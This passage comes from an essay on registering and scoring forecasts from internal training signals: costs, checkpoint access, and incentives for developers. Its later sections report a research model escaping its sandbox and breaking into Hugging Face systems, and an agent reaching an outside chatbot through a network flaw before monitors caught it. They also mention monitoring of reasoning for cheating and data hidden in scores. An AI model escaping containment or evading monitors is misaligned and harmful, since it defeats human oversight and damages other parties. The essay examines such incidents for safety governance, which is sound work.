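Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same shift across a much wider range of models. They fine-tuned models from before November 2023 on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, after which MMLU scores began to rise at about 1/23 of the pretraining compute previously needed. Compute alone then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%.

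Their study also raises a problem for using the emergence law on current models. Models from after November 2023 gained much less from fine-tuning, apparently because their pretraining already included similar tasks. The law depends on measuring how far fine-tuning moves the emergence point, and that movement may be small in a model already trained on such tasks.

Snell and colleagues did not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. *Bits That Count* distinguishes the two by measuring how much generalizable information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes a single example is enough to do it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to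 half the improvement of full fine-tuning. If such a small change makes a checkpoint pass the test, the model probably had the ability already, and an alarm at that checkpoint is late.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints that started with a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, generally performed better afterwards. Pass@k is therefore another baseline for forecasting performance after post-training, and measuring it requires many attempts at each problem but no extra training.

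However, fine-tuned scores depend on the fine-tuning procedure. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that base-model scores don't fully show how much each checkpoint will gain from post-training, and that the ranking of fine-tuning procedures can change between checkpoints. It also compares how efficiently models learn from extra data, and finds that a model with a lower starting score can overtake one with a higher score.

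Nobody appears to have registered an emergence-law forecast before a frontier run and then scored it. The best-supported baseline therefore has the same gap in its evidence as the internal signals. A developer could test both on the same checkpoints.

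## Access to checkpoints and what the test would cost

For a large training run, a basic advance test of an internal signal would use about 3% as much computation as the training. Adding sparse autoencoders and long fine-tunes would raise that to about 13%, and a full-scale blocked run would use as much computation as training the original model. These estimates are for a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of which are used for each token. The model trains on 20 trillion tokens, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 billion tokens, for a total of 200 checkpoints.

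Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^25 in total for the imaginary model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), states that pretraining Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 980,000 hours on H100s, a common type of Nvidia GPU. That is about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for each GPU. At that rate, the imaginary model would need about 11 million GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* prices an H100 at $2 an hour, while *Checkmate* (2025), a study of how to save checkpoints without slowing training, uses Google Cloud's list price of $11.06. Training would therefore cost between $22 million and $123 million in machine time alone.

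### Storage and probes

At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes and all 200 take up 400 terabytes. If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, a little above long-standing list prices for ordinary cloud storage, the developer would pay $10,000 a month. Some signals also need the state of the training algorithm, which typically adds about 12 bytes per parameter. Saving it would raise the total to 2.8 petabytes and the bill to $70,000 a month. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart after hardware failures, so most of the extra expense would come from keeping them.

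Running text through a checkpoint to compute a probe's accuracy takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 10 million tokens per checkpoint, the total across all checkpoints is 4 × 10^20 operations, or 0.003% of the training computation.

Real systems are slower than this suggests. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the imaginary model should take about three times as long per token. Reading 2 billion tokens would then take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

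Loading the checkpoints could take longer than reading them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint needs four machines with eight GPUs each. If each load takes half an hour, 200 loads would use another 3,200 GPU-hours. The whole job would still cost less than $10,000 at the lower GPU price and less than $50,000 at the higher one.

The developer should compute the probe's score as the model produces activations and then discard the activations, because storing them is expensive. Goodfire's activations for one layer and 3 billion tokens took up 33 terabytes after compression. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for models with up to 27 billion parameters. At $25 per terabyte per month, that much storage would cost $2.75 million a month.

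### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes much more compute to train than a probe because it has to learn many features from a lot of text. Goodfire collected its 3 billion tokens in about six hours on ten machines, which is roughly 480 GPU-hours. The same job on the imaginary model would take about 1,500 GPU-hours. Training an autoencoder with a million features might take another 500, if each activation is a list of about 16,000 numbers.

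One autoencoder for one layer would therefore cost about $4,000 at the lower price. But training a new one for every checkpoint would take 400,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6% of the computation used to train the model. Covering every layer of a 60-layer model would raise the share to about 60%.

A developer could speed up autoencoder training by starting each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for chat models faster by starting from those they had trained on the corresponding base models. Starting from the previous checkpoint might work less well early in the model's training, when activations change quickly. A method from He and colleagues avoids activations altogether by fitting shared features to the readout's weights at many checkpoints. This requires no text, but the features describe only the readout.

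### Behavioral tests and fine-tuning

The made-up registration for finding software flaws uses 300 programs and ten attempts at each, or 600,000 attempts over 200 checkpoints. If an attempt averages 100,000 tokens, the model writes 60 billion tokens in total. Models write more slowly than they read because they produce text one token at a time. If writing runs at a tenth of the speed of training, the attempts would take 111,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the training computation. Developers would run some of these evaluations anyway. *Olmo 3* notes that evaluating checkpoints takes a larger share of computation during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

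The fine-tune before each test could take almost no compute or more than any other part of the test. With 10 million tokens per checkpoint, it adds about 1,100 GPU-hours. *No Second Run*, whose training run is described below, fine-tuned 23 checkpoints, each on a set of 6.33 billion tokens. Doing this at all 200 checkpoints would add 1.27 trillion tokens of training, or 6.3% of the original run.

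A developer that waits until the end of the run to test checkpoints can avoid most of this expense. The scoring team could test every tenth checkpoint first, then test the ones around the point where the score passed the threshold. That would take about 30 tests instead of 200. The registration would have to specify this procedure, and the team might miss an ability that appeared and vanished between two of the first tests.

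### Small runs and staff

A developer could train the nine seeds that Howe's method needs at each of three sizes, with each run using a thousandth, a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of the main run's computation. These 27 runs would add 1% to the cost of training. Another 59 blocked runs at the middle size would add 0.6%. If none of the 59 set off the alarm, that would be enough to show a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

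The largest of these models would have about 3 billion active parameters and train on about 630 billion tokens, which may not be enough to learn to find software flaws. He and colleagues warn that the readout's lag behind the hidden states can distort evaluations of small, briefly trained models, so an internal signal might appear to have a longer lead time in the small runs than in the large one.

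Staff could easily cost more than the machines. Five people working for a year, at an assumed $400,000 each, would cost $2 million.

| Part of the test | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $11.06 an hour | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on every checkpoint | 4,200 | $8,400 | $46,000 | 0.04% |
| Behavioral test of every checkpoint | 111,000 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million | 1.0% |
| Small calibration and blocked runs | 177,000 | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | 1.6% |
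| New autoencoder for one layer at every checkpoint | 400,000 | $0.8 million | $4.4 million | 3.6% |
| Long fine-tune of every checkpoint | 700,000 | $1.4 million | $7.8 million | 6.3% |
| One full-scale blocked run | 11 million | $22 million | $123 million | 100% |

The first three rows, with a short fine-tune, make up the basic test. Its machine time would cost between $0.6 million and $3.2 million.

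### Why a full-scale blocked run costs as much as the model

The compute needed for training depends on the number of tokens and active parameters, whatever the text is about. If the developer replaces all the code in the training data with other text, the run still takes 11 million GPU-hours, or more than six weeks on 10,000 H100s.

One such run would also provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate, and 59 runs would cost about $1.3 billion even at the lower price. Stopping each run early would save money but miss any later false alarms.

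### The 801-30B run

*No Second Run* shows how these constraints affected a much smaller project. The Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI trained 801-30B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token, on 11.8 trillion tokens. Training used about one fifty-sixth of the imaginary model's computation but still took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and the team did only one full run.

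Before the main run, the team trained two pilots and stopped them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Together they used about a third as many tokens as the main run, but they couldn't have served as repeated runs for calibrating an alarm because the team changed the data and training settings along the way. One change cut the learning rate to less than a fifth of its original value. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. If the event had been an average score of 50, only the second pilot and the main run would have reached it by then.

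The team also compared four optimizer setups by training one model with each for about 600 billion tokens. It scored the models every 100 billion tokens, the same spacing as in the imaginary run. Developers make short runs like these to choose a training recipe. If they kept the checkpoints, they could use them to backtest internal signals without paying for more training.

The team logged internal metrics throughout, and one of them, MaxVio, looked like an early warning. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. MaxVio measures how far the busiest expert exceeds its fair share of tokens. In the second pilot, MaxVio passed 14 in layer 15, while the figure for the whole model looked normal. In the main run, it rose sharply in the same layer between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores improved more slowly over that period and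 had mostly leveled off by its end. *No Second Run* suggests that such metrics can reveal training problems while scores are still improving.

This warns of a problem with the training run but doesn't predict which ability comes next. But the team had already seen the problem in layer 15 during the pilot, so it could have registered a threshold for that layer before the main run. It reports no such threshold or prediction. Benchmark gains often slow late in training, so without a second run that kept the experts balanced, nobody can tell whether the imbalance contributed to the slowdown.

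Outsiders can't check this from what the team plans to release, which is the finished base model and the fine-tuning data. They would need the internal logs and intermediate checkpoints.

### Public checkpoints

Several groups do publish intermediate checkpoints:

| Models | Sizes include | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per model, mostly 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens) apart, closer together at the start |
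| OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | Hundreds for some models |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | Released |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion, with 23 billion active | Promised |

According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 for one OLMo model. Ai2's training runs have several stages with different data, and the step count restarts at each stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Olmo 3 checkpoints from a first stage of 1.4 million steps, a second of about 48,000 and a third of about 12,000. A forecast that spans more than one stage should therefore use tokens rather than steps to measure training progress.

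Researchers already use these collections to study when abilities appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's intermediate checkpoints were better predictors of what it would finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. This is encouraging for forecasting later stages of a training run from earlier ones, but the research concerned memorized text, not new abilities.

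The newest public models are getting closer to frontier size. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, presents a "360-open" model that outperforms the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model card *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, from IFM's next family, lists intermediate checkpoints as already released. For the largest model in that family, IFM has released only the final checkpoint and promises the intermediate ones later, according to *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*.

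Until IFM publishes those checkpoints, outside researchers can seal a rule for an alarm without knowing when the model gained any of its abilities. They could then run a blinded test once the checkpoints are out. IFM's own staff may already know when those abilities appeared, so they should not help write the rule. The test could cover only abilities that the finished model has, but the model is much larger than any in Howe's experiments.

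Publishing checkpoints lets anyone repeat the analysis, but it can't be undone. Anyone can copy the weights, including those from before any safety training, and fine-tune them for harmful uses. Publishing checkpoints adds little risk if the model's final weights are already public, but it would be reckless for a closed frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws. Readers also have to trust that the published series is complete and comes from a single run.

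### Researchers on the developer's premises

A developer can keep its weights private while letting outside researchers work on its machines. There are partial precedents. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2, another company's trillion-parameter model, but it needed no special access because the weights are public. In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 to test before release. Apollo tested that snapshot's behavior, but a test of an internal signal would need activations from a series of checkpoints.

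Visiting researchers would learn the model's architecture, its training schedule and perhaps something about its data. The developer would have to rely on contracts to keep this confidential. It can make stealing the weights much harder by limiting how much data leaves the building. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about five and a half years. Even if a thief compressed it to a quarter of its size, copying it would take more than a year. The researchers' scores and graphs would fit easily within that limit.

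The researchers need to know that they are studying the real checkpoints. The developer can rule out later changes to the files by publishing a hash of each file when saving it. To check that the checkpoints come from the run, the researchers could restart training from one and see whether it leads to the next. Repeating one interval of 100 billion tokens would cost about $110,000 at the lower GPU price. The repeat would also require the state of the training algorithm and the exact order of the data. In the 801-30B project, restarting with the work divided differently among the GPUs changed that order until the team fixed the software. Even a careful repeat would match only approximately, because large GPU clusters don't add up numbers in the same order each time.

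Keeping 200 checkpoints creates a security risk, because the last few are nearly as capable as the finished model and a thief would need only one of them. The developer should encrypt the checkpoints, keep them offline when not in use, and set a date for deleting them after the custodian publishes the verdict.

### Submitted code and self-scoring

Outsiders could instead submit code and receive only the scores, much as the earthquake testing centers run forecasters' models for them. The developer would run the code on machines without a network connection. The code could still hide information in the scores. A score stored at full precision holds up to 64 bits, so 200 scores could hide 1,600 bytes, enough for a password or a paragraph of training data. Rounding each score to one of 100 values reduces this to about 166 bytes. Both amounts are far too small to help anyone steal 2 terabytes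 of weights.

This arrangement suits a probe better than a sparse autoencoder. The code can fit a probe to labeled examples and report its accuracy without anyone looking inside the model. Finding the right autoencoder feature usually involves reading the texts that activate it, which the outsiders could not do. They would also have to trust the developer to run the code on the right checkpoints and report the results accurately. A custodian could reduce the need for that trust by sending an observer to watch the code run.

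The developer would disclose the least information if it scored itself against a sealed prediction. Only a hash leaves the company at first, and the file that the custodian later opens contains thresholds, layer numbers and dates. But outsiders would have to take almost everything else on trust: that the behavioral scores are honest, that testers tried equally hard at every checkpoint, and that nobody computed the signal early and then changed the training. If the developer published a hash of each score as its teams recorded it, outsiders could detect later edits, but not a score that was false from the start.

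| Form of access | What could leak | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoints | The weights, permanently | That the series is complete and comes from one run |
| Researchers on the premises | The architecture and training methods | That the checkpoints are the real ones, unless they repeat part of the training |
| Submitted code | A small amount of data hidden in the scores | That the developer ran the code correctly and returned the true scores |
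| Self-scoring | The contents of the sealed file, once opened | Nearly everything except the prediction itself |

For a first test on a closed model, the developer could score all 200 checkpoints itself and have one outside team rescore a random sample of 20. If the developer had falsified ten scores, the sample would include at least one of them about 66% of the time, or about 90% with a sample of 40. The outside team should choose the sample only after the developer has committed to all 200 scores, and should always add the checkpoints around the alarm and the event, because the test's result depends on those scores.

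## Why developers have rarely run or published such tests

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a forecast that it made from an internal signal and registered before a frontier training run. Outsiders can't tell whether developers never ran such tests or ran them and kept the results secret.

Developers do some forecasting that outsiders hardly see. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a team whose work includes forecasting frontier capabilities. Biderman and colleagues write that companies use loss predictions to catch problems early in a training run, but the researchers know this only from private conversations and are not aware of any clear public account. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball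 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has run one.

A prospective test would leave records inside the company, such as a prediction file dated before the run and checkpoints saved on a fixed schedule, and some outsiders could now look for them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluators could ask how many forecasts based on internal signals the company wrote down before its recent runs, and how many came true. The company could publish both numbers without disclosing the signals themselves.

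The answer would also help show why the tests are missing. The evaluators should find exploratory research but no dated predictions if the obstacle is scientific, and predictions that the company never released if the obstacle is secrecy.

| Possible explanation | What it would discourage | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows a precursor for most dangerous capabilities | Running a test | Researchers document the gap |
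| Behavioral tests already answer the question that matters for release | Running a test | Developers' safety policies document the priority |
| Training recipes change too often | Running a test | Mostly inferred |
| Results would reveal commercial secrets | Publishing a test | OpenAI acknowledges this cost for a similar disclosure |
| Failure is embarrassing, and an alarm could oblige the company to act | Both | Inferred |
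| No rule or journal requires a test | Both | The rules are public, but their effect on developers is inferred |

No developer appears to have publicly explained why it hasn't run or published such a test. Even where an obstacle is well documented, its influence on developers' decisions is an inference.

### No known precursor

A developer can't register an alarm for hacking ability without some idea of what to measure. Forecasting a model's abilities was an open problem when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed research on model internals in January 2025. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether current methods for studying internals can address the important failures that behavioral methods handle badly.

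Known precursors are scarce partly because few researchers look for them. According to Biderman and colleagues, most work on the circuits inside models examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and describes what the model computes but not how that computation developed. They think companies' production needs and anxiety about advanced AI have pushed the field toward explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. Such work could fully describe a hacking circuit without showing which part formed first.

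Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models handled unfamiliar inputs. A developer could also search for signals this way, by checking across many small runs which patterns appear before an ability does. This would work only for abilities that small models can learn, which probably excludes most of the dangerous ones.

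However, a first test could use a harmless ability, such as induction. Researchers already know a precursor for it, the previous-token head, and induction forms very early in the training of large models. A developer could register Howe's ratio rule, save closely spaced checkpoints at the start of a frontier run, and have a result soon afterwards. The result would have little direct value for safety, but it would show whether a rule measured in two-layer models holds in a frontier model, and the test would let the company rehearse the whole procedure. The lack of precursors is a good explanation for why nobody has an alarm for hacking, but it doesn't explain why nobody has published this easier test.

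### Behavioral tests and the decision to release

When a company decides whether to release a model, it mainly needs to know what the finished model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose policies contain capability thresholds. These thresholds describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. A behavioral test gives direct evidence of whether a model has such an ability, while an internal signal could at most suggest that the model will soon have it.

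Biderman and colleagues describe two attitudes that lead people not to pursue a deeper theory of AI. One is that theory is unnecessary as long as experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving the systems. The other is that safety researchers should reduce immediate harms because companies will release models whether or not anyone understands them. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they argue that without a predictive theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and success with one size of model provides limited guidance about the next.

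Behavioral tests take more machine time than a probe, but developers run many of them anyway, and a test of an internal signal needs them too. The signal therefore adds work, mostly for the people who have to find and check it.

The best reply is that release is no longer the only decision that depends on a model's abilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold during development requires safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Research use can also be riskier than ordinary use. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. If the company had a warning that a model was close to a dangerous ability, it could tighten security around work like this before a behavioral test could confirm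 the ability.

That is a good argument for forecasting, but not necessarily for using internal signals. A developer could also forecast the ability by fine-tuning early checkpoints, as Snell and colleagues did. That method has better backtests on large language models than any internal signal.

### Changing recipes

Developers may doubt that a rule measured on one model would still apply to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a University of Oxford report, attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus in this area to the rapid pace of technological change. OpenAI raises a similar concern in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It expects its training guidelines to change as it learns more, and says that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation partly because new complexity emerges at each level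 of capability.

Neither source discusses internal signals, and outsiders don't know how much a frontier recipe changes from one model to the next. The direct evidence comes from much smaller projects. Howe's fixed gap did not hold when the learning rate changed, and the 801-30B team changed its recipe between pilot runs.

But a rule only has to hold for one run, because a developer could recalibrate the signal on small runs before each large one, much as OpenAI fitted its forecast of GPT-4's loss to smaller models. Recalibrating would take an estimated 1–2% of the main run's computation. Biderman and colleagues make a related point in response to skeptics who think neural networks are too complex for theory. They argue that approximate rules can still be useful if they constrain what researchers expect.

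Recipe changes are probably a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where a company may have to alter the training environment partway through. OpenAI did this after a model gained limited internet access on September 20, 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added barriers to the network at two independent levels. A pause doesn't change a model's weights, but new limits on its tools may change what it learns afterwards, so an interval registered in August might not have been valid in October.

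### Commercial secrets

OpenAI has acknowledged that publishing information about training helps its competitors. In November 2026 its chief scientist released internal measurements of perplexity, which is equivalent to the loss, from the company's pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that releasing them put OpenAI at a real disadvantage.

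Information about timing could be especially valuable to rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A public record of the week a model learned to find software flaws would help rivals estimate how far behind they were, and releasing intermediate checkpoints would reveal even more.

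OpenAI published its perplexity figures anyway, because Pachocki considered shared safety measures more urgent than the commercial cost. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for the disclosure and saying it had shared more than Anthropic.

Publishing a forecast's result would reveal less than publishing a loss curve. A developer could report that the event came after 1.2 times as many training tokens as the alarm did, without disclosing either count, the training data or the date. It could also wait to publish until the model was out of date. OpenAI's arrangements with embedded evaluators already include rules on publication and disclosure periods, which could cover a delayed result. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold checkpoints and training curves but a weak one to withhold a forecast's result, and it doesn't prevent a company from running the test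 privately.

### Embarrassment and the obligation to act

Developers may have avoided making forecasts for fear of being wrong in public. No developer has said this, so the explanation is an inference from ordinary incentives. If a company seals a prediction that turns out to be wrong, critics can quote it, and the company can avoid that risk by making no prediction.

OpenAI has disclosed worse things than a wrong forecast, but its openness about incidents may not extend to failed forecasts, which are easy to conceal. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident and described it as a warning shot, though an attack on another company would have been hard to conceal anyway. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun,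 any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when people disagree.

Failed predictions can be useful to researchers. Before running any experiments, the Pythia team predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text it saw later in training. Their first results suggested that training order made no difference. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the original prediction. If the team had not reported its hypothesis after the first result, other researchers would have had less reason to check it.

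An alarm that proved correct could be more awkward for a company than a failed forecast. If a developer registers an alarm for hacking ability and it goes off during a run, the company has a dated record of the warning, and staff, regulators or courts may later ask what it did. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect them from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this argument and agrees with it. Under such a standard, a lawyer could present an ignored alarm as evidence of carelessness. But a lawyer could also argue that a careful company would have looked for warnings, so avoiding the test is not clearly safer.

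OpenAI has issued at least one public capability warning and then acted on it. It said that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The warning was much looser than a registered forecast, because "might" is hard to score. But it was public and turned out to be right, and OpenAI accepted the safeguard requirement that followed.

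A developer can also compute the signal only after the run, or register a modest response in advance, to limit what it must do if there is an alarm.

### What laws and voluntary codes require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety protocols and incident reporting. Neither law requires a developer to predict when a model will gain an ability during training.

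The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring such tests. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to running lighter evaluations at preset points during a model's development, and to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. These estimates are forecasts, but a company can base them on surveys or on other people's forecasts, and nobody has to publish how accurate they turned out to be.

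OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets the California law and the EU code. Its risk assessments apply to released models and to some internal models, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A half-trained checkpoint would usually fall outside both groups. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under the EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if post-training changes what a model can do. These reports cover abilities a model already has. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond the law, so the framework doesn't rule out private forecasts.

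In voluntary guidance from 2023, the UK government recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. A rule for internal signals could follow the same pattern.

Academic publishing does little to encourage such tests either. Registered reports remain rare in machine learning. Biderman and colleagues argue that most AI research tries to improve scores on particular benchmarks and doesn't produce theories that make testable predictions. A forecast that took months and failed may also be harder to publish than a new signal that looks good on old checkpoints. This is an inference, but it fits the literature on internal signals, where retrospective studies greatly outnumber prospective ones.

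No rule required OpenAI to forecast GPT-4's programming score or to release its perplexity figures, so the absence of a rule can't fully explain why such tests are rare. Companies sometimes adopt practices to attract staff. Amodei claims that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. If he is right, one developer's published test could put pressure on the others without legislation.

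### The safety measures of late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behavior, but have no separate category for capability forecasts. A registered forecast would fit well in such a document, because the decision to continue training depends partly on what the model will be able to do next.

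OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections from training to release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating models and monitoring what they do. It also tests how easy a model is to monitor, for instance whether a model that intends to cheat mentions it in its written reasoning. On September 20, for example, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the training network. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. A central control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These improvements shorten the time between bad behavior and the response to it, whereas an internal alarm would have to go off before the behavior began.

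OpenAI has also suggested that companies agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and that OpenAI has left open the exact threshold and how to pass the check. OpenAI proposes using perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. That would give the loss curve an official role before internal signals, which have to beat it as a baseline.

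Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He mentions no internal alarm there and no forecast for the next run. But such a delay gives a company time before a frontier run to choose a signal, test its code on old checkpoints and seal a prediction.

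Amodei's proposed legislation would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators would be the most useful of these for a prospective test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants them to help assess training processes as well as finished models, so they would be present at the right time to hold a sealed file and watch the scoring. Neither company appears to have announced that its evaluators will register a forecast.
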